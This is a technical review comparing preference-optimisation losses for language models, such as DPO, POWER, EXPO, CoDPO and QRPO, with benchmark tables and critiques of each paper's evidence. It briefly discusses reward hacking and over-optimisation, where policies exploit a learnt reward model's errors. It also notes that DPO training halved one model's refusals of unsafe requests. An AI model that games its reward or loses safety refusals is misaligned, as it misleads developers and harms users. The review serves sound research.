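Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, drop the assumption that the preference data come from the reference model. Developers often train on public datasets of other models' responses, so a response can be common under the reference model and rare in the data, or the reverse. Labels are also partly random, and a rare response has too few of them to offset a misleading one.

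In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that is rare in the data looks good by chance, and training raises its probability. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between A and B and a single comparison between B and C, which C happens to win. With a separate score for each response, DPO learns the right margin between A and B from the many comparisons. But it can keep reducing its loss on the comparison between B and C by raising C's score without limit.

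Type II is the reverse case, in which a strong starting model gets worse. A good response is rare in the data and loses its only comparison, so training lowers the probability that the reference model had correctly given it.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both failures can occur in small problems with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. For Type I, policies trained with DPO, IPO or SimPO fall more than 0.15 short of the best available reward with a probability of at least 10%, for any β. The same holds for χPO when β is at most ⅓. For Type II, the starting model is already the best available policy, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with the same probability. Their proof restricts the scores so that no probability can approach zero, so the failure doesn't require margins to grow without bound. It can also occur when divergence from the reference model is small.

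These are existence proofs. More data would eventually correct a wrong label on any response with fixed coverage, so the examples have to make the rare response rarer as the dataset grows. Real datasets resemble these examples in that almost every response appears exactly once, but a neural network also learns about a response from similar ones, which the three-response problems exclude.

Their remedy has two parts. POWER starts from an objective with a weighted entropy bonus, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), in place of the KL penalty, and considers the worst reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. With weights of 1/|y|, the loss to minimise becomes

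−log σ(β[s_w − s_l + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|]) − ηβ s_w,

where s is a response's average log-probability per token. This is close to SimPO with a supervised term. The supervised term counts how often a response won, so in the Type I example B has about 730 wins behind it and C has one. The same counting makes POWER fail on the Type II problem, because a good response that never won gets no support.

The second part, dynamic labels, deals with that case. Each pair starts with its recorded label, which then drifts toward the value at which the gradient would be zero. For a common pair, the policy learns the preference before the label has drifted far. For a rare pair, the label reaches the policy's current estimate first, so the gradient fades and the policy stays near its starting point. The method can't distinguish rare wrong labels from rare right ones, so it discounts both.

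The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. The Base models were trained on existing datasets, and the Instruct models were trained on pairs of their own responses.

| Method | HelpSteer2, Base | HelpSteer2, Instruct | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
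| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

The full method led in all four settings, and dynamic labels added between two and four points. Its score on the mathematics test GSM8K improved or stayed within a point of the starting model's, while SimPO's fell by up to 13.7 points. But benchmark scores can't show that fewer rare mislabelled pairs caused the gain, because POWER also differs from DPO in its length normalisation and supervised term.

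The results for χPO fit its theory well. χPO did far worse than DPO on the existing datasets, where the sampling condition fails, and slightly better on the models' own responses, where the condition roughly holds. The small advantage suggests that the stronger penalty matters less in practice than the difference between the two bounds implies, though the designers of a competing method ran these tests.

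### Explicit regularisation in EXPO

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, find a different fault in losses that compare π with π_ref inside the margin. If the reference model already answers some prompts exactly as people would want and others badly, training should ideally leave the first group alone and improve the second. They prove that, under mild conditions on the labels, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO can do this. If the trained policy improves on the second group, it must get worse on the first.

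Suppose annotators prefer response B to response A 73% of the time, and the reference model already gives B 73% of the time and A 27%. With β at 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where the margin is the policy's log-odds of B over A minus the reference model's. The policy therefore moves to 88% and 12%. Because the margin starts at zero whatever the reference model has learned, the loss doesn't account for the fact that the model already matched the annotators' preferences.

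Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues take the ideal policy to be one that reflects the spread of people's preferences. A developer who wants the highest reward would welcome B at 88%, and the shared objective favours the same shift. As β approaches zero, the optimum of the shared objective always gives the single best response, whereas Hu and colleagues' strong interpolation criterion requires the policy to approach the ideal distribution. The criterion also requires the policy to approach the reference model as β grows without bound.

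EXPO meets such criteria by dropping the implicit reward and adding regularisation directly. In a simple loss of this kind, one term fits the policy's ratio π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) to the annotators' choices, and a separate term penalises divergence from the reference model. If the reference model already matches the annotators on a prompt, both terms are at their minimum when the policy equals the reference model, so the loss does not push the policy away from it. The EXPO losses depend on the true preference distribution, which nobody observes, but Hu and colleagues prove that recorded comparisons give unbiased estimates of the gradient.

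In a controlled test with known preferences, the DPO-style losses converged to degenerate policies, but EXPO did not. On real preference data, EXPO's responses had higher win rates than those of DPO-based models. The controlled test confirms the mathematics, since Hu and colleagues designed it around the conditions they had analysed. The win rates are less direct evidence, because picking the better of two answers doesn't test whether a model preserved the spread of people's preferences.

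### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the same dependence on the reference model but reach a stronger conclusion, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a hidden assumption. Write δ for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy favours the preferred response. The shared objective's optimum has

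δ* = δ_ref + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

If the reference model assigns a sufficiently higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, δ* is negative and the optimal policy still ranks the rejected response higher. The unstated assumption is that this never happens in the training data.

The earlier variant of the toy example, with reference probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, violates it. In that variant δ_ref is −1.79, and a reward gap of 1 with β = 1 raises δ only to −0.79. Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF would stop at that value, while DPO would keep increasing δ because its loss always falls as δ rises. They conclude that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives in such cases.

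The argument proves less than the paper claims. DPO moves past the RLHF optimum in the proof because every label favours the same response. Under that condition, it does so when δ* is positive too. If the labels include the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the DPO loss for the pair is lowest at exactly δ*, whatever its sign. The paper concedes in its appendix that the substitution behind DPO doesn't need the assumption. The sign of δ* determines whether the common optimum ranks the pair correctly, not whether the two methods share an optimum.

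DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the wrong response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47 across the training pairs. If the preferred response's log-probability starts 47 below the rejected one's, the margin must reach 4.7 at β = 0.1 before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. By then, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01.

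Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs violate the assumption, but that figure is hard to interpret. The average reward correction was only 0.20, which implies a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the scale the formula requires. Differences in length also contribute to δ_ref.

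Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds γ times the average of δ to the shared objective and derives the loss

−log σ(m − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This is DPO with a required lead that is larger when the reference model gives both responses little probability. In the toy variant, the bracketed term is 11.7, and any γ above 0.068 puts B ahead of A.

However, the derivation has a gap, because the new objective has no maximum. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, δ grows without limit while the KL divergence stays finite. The loss is derived from a point where the gradient is zero, which isn't the best policy. The formula also can't apply literally to long responses. If 100 tokens have an average probability of 0.5, 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰, and every pair would always get full weight. That is the unweighted loss that made models degenerate in Rafailov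 and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues report a γ of 0.25, so they presumably normalised the probabilities in some way. A second version, with a hard minimum for δ, avoids the reciprocals, but they leave testing it to later work.

In a comparison of ten preference methods for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Constrained Preference Optimization had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9 for SimPO and 25.1 for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6, against 30.0 for SimPO and 28.9 for DPO, with uncertainty of about two points either way. Its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is probably real, but its other leads are too small to rely on. All the AlpacaEval figures are also surprisingly low. Rashidinejad and Tian measured 33.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training, though Yang and colleagues measured 13.5.

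A test with damaged reference models gives the method stronger support. The researchers damaged the model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the data, then ran preference training on the rest.

| Share of data used to damage the reference model | Pairs violating the assumption | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
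| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

These are length-controlled win rates from a newer judge, under which the undamaged model reached 34.0 with the paper's method. An advantage of 8 to 12 points is large. Treating every negative δ_ref as zero in the DPO loss gave 23.9 on the undamaged model, so the size of the extra margin matters as well as its sign. The required lead helps when a developer knows that the reference model has learned the wrong preferences, as in this test.

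### Preferences that conflict with another criterion

A required lead makes training push harder on a pair. Sometimes the better course is to push less, because the preferred response is worse in some other respect. A cost constraint is the direct way to handle this. For the problem with two groups of people, Latham and Moharrami show that the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((r₁(x,y) + λ r₂(x,y))/β),

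where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards and λ is the smallest weight that satisfies the minimum. In the toy example, a minimum of 0.6 for the second group gives λ = 0.56 and probabilities of 0.343, 0.400 and 0.257. The second group's requirement costs B about a quarter of the probability it has under P.

The minimum on the second group's average reward requires a fixed zero point, which preference comparisons can't provide. Adding a constant to all of that group's rewards leaves the comparisons unchanged but could turn a violation into compliance. Latham and Moharrami suggest that developers can instead require a certain change from the reference model's average reward, because the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Both requirements apply to the average over all prompts, so neither protects against a bad answer to a particular prompt.

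*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) handles a second criterion within the DPO loss. Liu and Yan call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response scores worse on that criterion. When the criterion is brevity, 57% of the pairs in the HelpSteer2 dataset are conflict pairs. In pairs they built from GSM8K problems, where the preference is for detailed explanations, the preferred answer is the incorrect one 71% of the time. Small DPO updates on conflict pairs tend to worsen the model's score on the second criterion, while updates on the other pairs tend to improve it.

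Their diagnostic, which a developer can compute before training, is the total cost saved across the other pairs divided by the total cost added across conflict pairs. A value of 1 or more means that the two effects should roughly cancel or better, and ordinary DPO is enough. Below 1, their method, CoDPO, reduces the weights of conflict pairs, most of all the severe ones, until the average weight equals the diagnostic. It also changes the loss for each pair to

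−w log σ(m + βλΔc),

where w is the weight and Δc the cost of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. On a conflict pair the shift makes the margin look larger than it is, so DPO pushes less. During training, λ rises whenever the estimated cost does, up to a fixed maximum. The shift is equivalent to subtracting βλ times the cost from the reward, which makes CoDPO a cost penalty in the form of a margin, with no guaranteed limit on the cost.

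The diagnostic correctly predicted the direction of the effect in six datasets. But only one of them needed no intervention, and it was an easy case because just 2.5% of its pairs were in conflict. Removing all conflict pairs reduced the downside but kept at most 41% of DPO's gain in preference learning.

The evidence for the full method is inconsistent. Liu and Yan report the change in cost under ordinary DPO twice, once when they vary the weight on conflict pairs and once when they compare methods. The two cost figures differ, although the model's measured preference for the chosen responses is the same both times.

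| Dataset and cost | Diagnostic | DPO, weight experiment | DPO, method comparison | CoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, characters | 0.71 | +20 | +59 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K, probability of error | 0.40 | +0.059 | +0.129 | +0.082 |
| ARC, probability of error | 0.72 | +0.019 | +0.055 | +0.046 |
| Math-Calc, probability of error | 0.80 | +0.026 | +0.071 | +0.066 |

CoDPO has less overhead than DPO on all four datasets if the larger DPO figures are used. With the smaller figures, its overhead is about the same on HelpSteer2 and greater on the other three.

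The cost estimate also uses only the two responses in each pair and normalises their probabilities to sum to one. Policies P and Q would therefore get the same estimate, even though Q hardly ever gives either response. A judge that read newly generated answers to the HelpSteer2 prompts found little difference between the methods. It preferred CoDPO in 14.1% of comparisons and DPO in 10.5%, and called the rest ties.

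## Experiments that compare the two approaches

Papers that introduce a new loss usually compare it with older ones, but the model, data and amount of tuning vary from paper to paper. The most useful comparisons use the same starting model, prompts and source of feedback for every method, so that the methods differ mainly in how they use the feedback.

### One reward model as annotator and judge

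Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches using Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large NVIDIA reward model, in place of human annotators. It labelled the training data and also scored the trained models. This circularity was deliberate, because the experiment measures how well each method optimises for a given reward model's preferences, not whether those preferences are good. In a trial run, the reward model's average score rose clearly during training, while the score on MT-Bench, an ordinary benchmark, fluctuated too much to be useful.

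The experiments started from supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For 120,000 prompts from real chats, the researchers sampled several responses from the starting model. They labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a randomly chosen one of the others as rejected. DPO used only these labels, while the losses in the Reward-aware Preference Optimization family also used the scores. These losses measured either the Bernoulli KL distance or the squared distance between implicit and explicit reward gaps.

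The table gives win rates against the starting model, as scored by the judge. The chat prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Offline methods used two responses per prompt, and online methods used four. The 8B figures average three runs, and the 70B figures come from single runs.

| Method | 8B: chat prompts | 8B: AlpacaEval prompts | 70B: chat prompts | 70B: AlpacaEval prompts |
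|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO, offline | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO, offline | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Bernoulli KL distance, offline | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared distance, offline | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Bernoulli KL distance, online | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
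| Squared distance, online | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Bernoulli KL distance, online, learnt reward model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Squared distance, online, learnt reward model | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

The scores brought no measurable benefit in offline training. DPO and the Bernoulli KL distance performed about equally well on the 8B model, and DPO was one to three points ahead on the 70B model. The scale factor η may be part of the reason, since a large value brings the KL distance close to DPO. DPO raised the 8B model's average score by only 0.22, so gaps of about 0.2 matter in this experiment. A gap of that size corresponds to a choice probability of 55% when η is 1 and 99.8% when η is 30.

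The squared distance did worse than the KL distance offline, by 7 points on chat prompts with the 8B model and almost 10 with the 70B model. Its sensitivity to extreme reward gaps could explain the result, but the experiment did not test this separately. The KL distance also had a second setting to tune, which may have contributed to the difference. Using four scored responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference offline.

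Online training removed most of the squared distance's disadvantage on the 8B model, which scored 77.9 and 78.6 on chat prompts with the two distances. This fits the earlier derivation, in which steps on the squared distance follow the gradient of the shared objective only when the responses come from the current policy.

On the 70B model, the KL distance scored 7 points higher than the squared distance. Reward also rose faster during training with the KL distance, and divergence from the reference model rose more slowly. Several runs with the squared distance crashed partway, and its score in the table comes from the best saved checkpoint. Unlike the squared distance, the KL distance limits the weight of any one response. The choice of distance therefore seems to matter mainly for stability, although a single run of each is weak evidence for the size of the gap.

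Reward quality made a much larger difference. For the last two rows, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference data and used it in place of the judge. The learnt model's score kept rising during training while the judge's score fell. The researchers kept the checkpoint from each run that the judge scored highest on validation prompts, but even that checkpoint was only slightly better than the starting model.

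DPO learned directly from the same preference data and scored 13 points higher on the 8B model and 29 points higher on the 70B model. An offline contrastive loss can therefore beat online training against a poor reward model when developers have only labels. Sun and colleagues did not look for the best way to train the reward model, and a better reward model might have reversed the result.

### Reward gaps and absolute targets in the QRPO study

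Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. ArmoRM, a public reward model, provided all the feedback on chat responses. DPO and SimPO used which of two responses scored higher, REBEL used the difference between the scores, and QRPO used how each response ranked among responses from the reference model. REBEL ran for only one round with a fixed reference model, so its loss was the same squared distance between reward gaps that Sun and colleagues tested.

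For each model and dataset, the researchers tried six training set-ups, combining two starting models with three kinds of response pair. The starting model was either the released model or a version fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The pairs were the dataset's own, the best and worst of six new responses from the starting model, or two new responses chosen at random. In each set-up, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and β and used a validation set to choose which model to report. Magpie-Air contains responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than the two they trained, while UltraFeedback's responses are of lower quality. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

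| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

On Llama, QRPO beat DPO by 3 and 10 points and SimPO by 1 and 3 points. On Mistral, its lead over SimPO was close to zero, and with UltraFeedback QRPO, DPO and SimPO all scored 38.8. REBEL scored below DPO in three of the four comparisons and only 0.1 above it in the other. These results and those of Sun and colleagues make it doubtful that fitting raw reward gaps with a squared loss improves on learning from the preference order alone.

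QRPO's lead on Llama with UltraFeedback also depends on whether the evaluation corrects for length. Its ordinary win rate was 65.6%, almost 16 points above its length-controlled win rate, which suggests that its responses were long. SimPO's ordinary win rate was 39.2%, well below its length-controlled one. Length correction also affects the comparison of average ArmoRM scores on held-out prompts. QRPO scored 0.156 to SimPO's 0.154 with the correction, but 0.150 to SimPO's 0.154 without it.

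The programming experiment used LeetCode problems, and the reward for a solution was the share of tests it passed. The starting Llama model's solutions passed 20.9% of tests on average. This rose to 22.3% with SimPO, 26.1% with REBEL, 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO, but fell to 18.8% with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions. The margins of error were 1.4 points for DPO and 1.0 for QRPO, so QRPO was probably slightly better than DPO.

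Matrenok and colleagues attribute the programming result to information lost when test scores are converted to preferences. DPO receives the same label for a pair of solutions that pass 90% and 80% of the tests as for a pair that pass 90% and 0%. But REBEL keeps the size of these gaps and still did worse than DPO. Unlike REBEL, QRPO learns from each response separately and replaces rewards with ranks, which limit the influence of extreme scores much as the KL distance does. The experiment cannot show which of these two changes helped.

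### Whether numerical rewards reduce length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also tested whether the methods had learned to favour long responses. They sampled responses from each trained model and compared each response's length with the typical length of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. They then checked whether longer responses had higher implicit rewards, which would mean that training had raised the probability of long responses more than that of short ones.

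For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher implicit rewards under both DPO and SimPO. The length normalisation in SimPO's loss made responses shorter on average but did not remove this trend. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

ArmoRM's designers trained it to counteract length bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that this correction survives in the numerical score but is lost when the score becomes a preference label. This may be true of REBEL, but it fits QRPO poorly because, in the Magpie-Air experiments, QRPO used only one reference response per prompt, which also reduced the score to the result of a single comparison. QRPO's lack of length bias must have some other cause, perhaps its fixed target for each response or the particular settings of the one model they examined. Its high uncorrected win rate with UltraFeedback also suggests that the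 result may not carry over to other data.

### Eight losses under equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much of the reported difference between offline losses remains when all of them are compared under the same conditions. They trained models with each loss after a separate supervised phase, using at least six values of β and usually several learning rates. The study took about 651 GPU-days. The comparison includes losses with fixed targets, which are the simplest kind of reward-distance loss, but it does not cover numerical rewards because all the losses used preference labels.

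In a summarisation test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding and tuning β raised the win rate by 7 points for ORPO and by 43 points for ASFT, a related loss that scores each response separately. Most of the gains that papers report for a new loss are smaller.

After tuning, the methods performed similarly on the summarisation task. Models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with a set of reference summaries, and the model trained with ASFT won 87.2%. On UltraFeedback, models of the same size again showed no clear ranking of the methods.

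In larger models, pairwise losses consistently outperformed pointwise ones. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores. A loss is called pointwise here if at least part of it scores each response by itself. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO had win rates from 19.0 to 21.5. Among the four pointwise losses, APO-Zero scored 17.3, Cal-DPO 15.2, NCA 15.1 and ASFT 13.5. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks.

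A permutation test compared the division into pairwise and pointwise losses with all 70 ways of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four. On the 8B model it gave p = 0.014 (1 in 70), the lowest value the test can produce. When each loss's three best configurations were averaged, every pairwise loss still scored higher than every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2, so the result did not depend on a single favourable setting.

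The comparison of IPO with Cal-DPO is especially relevant to reward-distance constraints. IPO, which sets a fixed target for the margin, scored about the same as DPO. Cal-DPO, which scored almost four points lower, adds two squared terms to a contrastive loss. These terms pull the log ratio of the preferred response toward 1/(2β) and that of the rejected response toward −1/(2β). These targets are the same for every pair of responses, whereas QRPO's vary with the quality of each response, so Cal-DPO's result does not apply directly to QRPO.

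Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses do worse because they also adjust the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share. Suppose both responses have a score of 2 and β is 1. A pairwise logistic loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, each with a strength of 0.5, so the average score doesn't change. ASFT pushes the preferred response up with a strength of 0.12 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.88, so the average falls. On their account, correcting the shared score uses capacity that the model could have used to fix pairs it still orders wrongly. The gap should therefore appear only on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and both kinds of loss fail on tasks that are too hard.

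Controlled experiments on small problems and an analysis of real data support this account, but it is still unclear whether correcting the shared score helps. In the three-response example, the correction would move policy Q toward P. On chat benchmarks, the models seem to have done better without it, perhaps because their network and supervised phase already prevented the worst shifts.

Chen and colleagues found that NCA, a pointwise loss, far outperformed DPO, a pairwise loss, on mathematics when they trained a Mistral model on the UltraInteract dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematical pairs from the same dataset and found that pairwise losses matched or outperformed pointwise ones. NCA's earlier advantage may therefore have depended on the model or on the settings for DPO.

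With only 5–10% of the supervised data in UltraChat, or about 10,000 to 21,000 examples, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset.

### Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset

Over-optimisation occurs when a training objective keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse. This happened in Sun and colleagues' online runs, where the learnt reward rose and the judge's score fell. Offline contrastive training has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy can keep fitting the preference pairs more closely after its own responses have stopped improving. The win rates in Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiment followed this pattern with all six losses.

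Kim and colleagues followed the same process over the course of training. They trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to label pairs of summaries. One version of DPO made five passes over pairs sampled from the starting model. Another sampled new pairs from the current policy before each pass. Averaged over five runs of each version, the win rate with fixed pairs levelled off early and declined after the first pass, while the win rate with new pairs kept improving. Both versions used a β of 0.1, which did not prevent the decline with fixed pairs.

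The version with new pairs also received about five times as many labels, so some of its advantage could come from the extra data rather than from sampling the current policy. A run with five different batches sampled from the starting model would separate the two causes.

The NVIDIA experiment provides part of that control. Its online 70B runs used at most 16,000 prompts with four responses each, or 64,000 scored responses. The comparable offline run used 120,000 prompts with four responses each, or 480,000 scored responses. With the KL distance, online training won 85.7% of comparisons on chat prompts and offline training won 77.1%, so having more scored responses did not make up for using responses generated before training began.

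Refreshing the data occasionally was enough to recover most of that difference. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of training with the KL distance on the 70B model, and each round started from the latest policy and used it as the reference model. In the offline version, they generated a new dataset before each round.

| Round | Offline within each round | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 85.7 |
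| 2 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

These are win rates on chat prompts. Newer responses may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the later rounds also included new prompts and each change of reference model let the policy move further from the original reference model. Even so, a developer who can generate data in two or three large batches may not need to sample during every training step, which is slow and harder to run efficiently.

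### Coverage and the value of new responses

Kim and colleagues' theory of coverage offers a reason why online data has an advantage. Offline learning can need on the order of C/ε² preference pairs, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the permitted error. This limit applies to any method that learns only from preferences between the starting model's responses, so changing the loss does not remove it.

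For online DPO, the number is on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R bounds the size of the policy's parameters. With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the offline number is 100,000 and the online number is about 3,700.

If the responses in a dataset came from another model, that model's coverage matters instead. A stronger model may already produce the responses that the target policy should favour, so the dataset's original responses can be better than new ones from the model in training. The results of the QRPO study fit this prediction. Most methods did best with the original responses on Magpie-Air and with new responses on UltraFeedback.

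Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes C from the bound and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and the other half from a fixed distribution that varies as evenly as possible in every feature. In the three-response example, this distribution would include response C even if the policy almost never produced it. Constructing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for free text.

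The second experiment compared preference labels with reward gaps under both kinds of sampling. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used UltraFeedback prompts and took all feedback from ArmoRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0. The offline runs made three passes through the data, except for REBEL, which made five.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
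|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Bernoulli KL distance | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with past gains subtracted | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Every method improved with new data, and after three rounds the differences between methods were smaller than the gain from sampling online. DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, although it used only the order of the two responses. On ordinary win rate, the KL distance and DPO were about equal, at 44.1 and 43.5. As in the NVIDIA experiment, using the size of the reward gap brought no clear benefit when the same reward model produced both the labels and the scores.

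REBEL's score fell after the third round, as Kim and colleagues had predicted from its moving reference point, but it fell by less than one point. The corrected version finished only 0.3 points above REBEL's best round. These results weakly support the theory that repeated rounds overshoot the target policy. The theory is about the whole distribution of responses, which could become much narrower before a win rate changed.

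The trained models did not lose the general abilities that Kim and colleagues measured. The starting model scored 75.9 on GSM8K, and the online models scored between 76.1 and 77.6. When Meng and colleagues trained the same starting model with DPO, its GSM8K score fell by almost 19 points. Both results involve the DPO loss, so the drop must depend on other choices, such as the data, the learning rate or β.

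### Outcomes that win rates and reward scores miss

AlpacaEval compares a policy's responses to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model, and a reward model scores each response. Both assess text generated by the policy, so they can detect some failures that the training loss misses. In the three-response example, policy Q would have an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.54 for P and 0.30 for the reference model.

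Average reward does not include the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A policy that always gave response B would have an average reward of 1, higher than P's, but would score below the reference model on the shared objective. With real models, the lost variety might matter for creative writing or for questions on which people disagree. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that maximising reward can hide a collapse onto a few responses.

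Choosing settings by these scores favours weak regularisation. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, far below the common value of 0.1. Most of the best models in Matrenok and colleagues' study also came from training with a low β on existing responses. They note that papers tend to report their best results in this setting, which they consider unsuitable for general-purpose models. The methods may therefore rank differently at the settings a developer would use than at those that give the best chat scores.

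Safety needs separate tests because a win rate on ordinary instructions does not measure refusals. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO more than halved the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused unsafe requests. A high reward score does not guarantee safety either, unless the reward model has learned to recognise harmful help. Tests of knowledge and mathematics, such as those Kim and colleagues ran, measure damage to those abilities rather than to safety.

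Robustness is also hard to infer from an average over single-turn prompts, because it includes whether a model behaves consistently when a user rewords a request, argues with it over several turns or tries to manipulate it. When the same reward model provides both the training signal and the test score, as in the NVIDIA experiment, any response that exploits its errors counts as a success. Adding a second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward model.

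A safety comparison would have to measure how often the model refuses unsafe requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, at several values of β and several points in training. A loss that gives the best chat score at β = 0.003 might need a much higher β to keep both refusal rates acceptable, and the relevant chat score would then be the one at that higher β.
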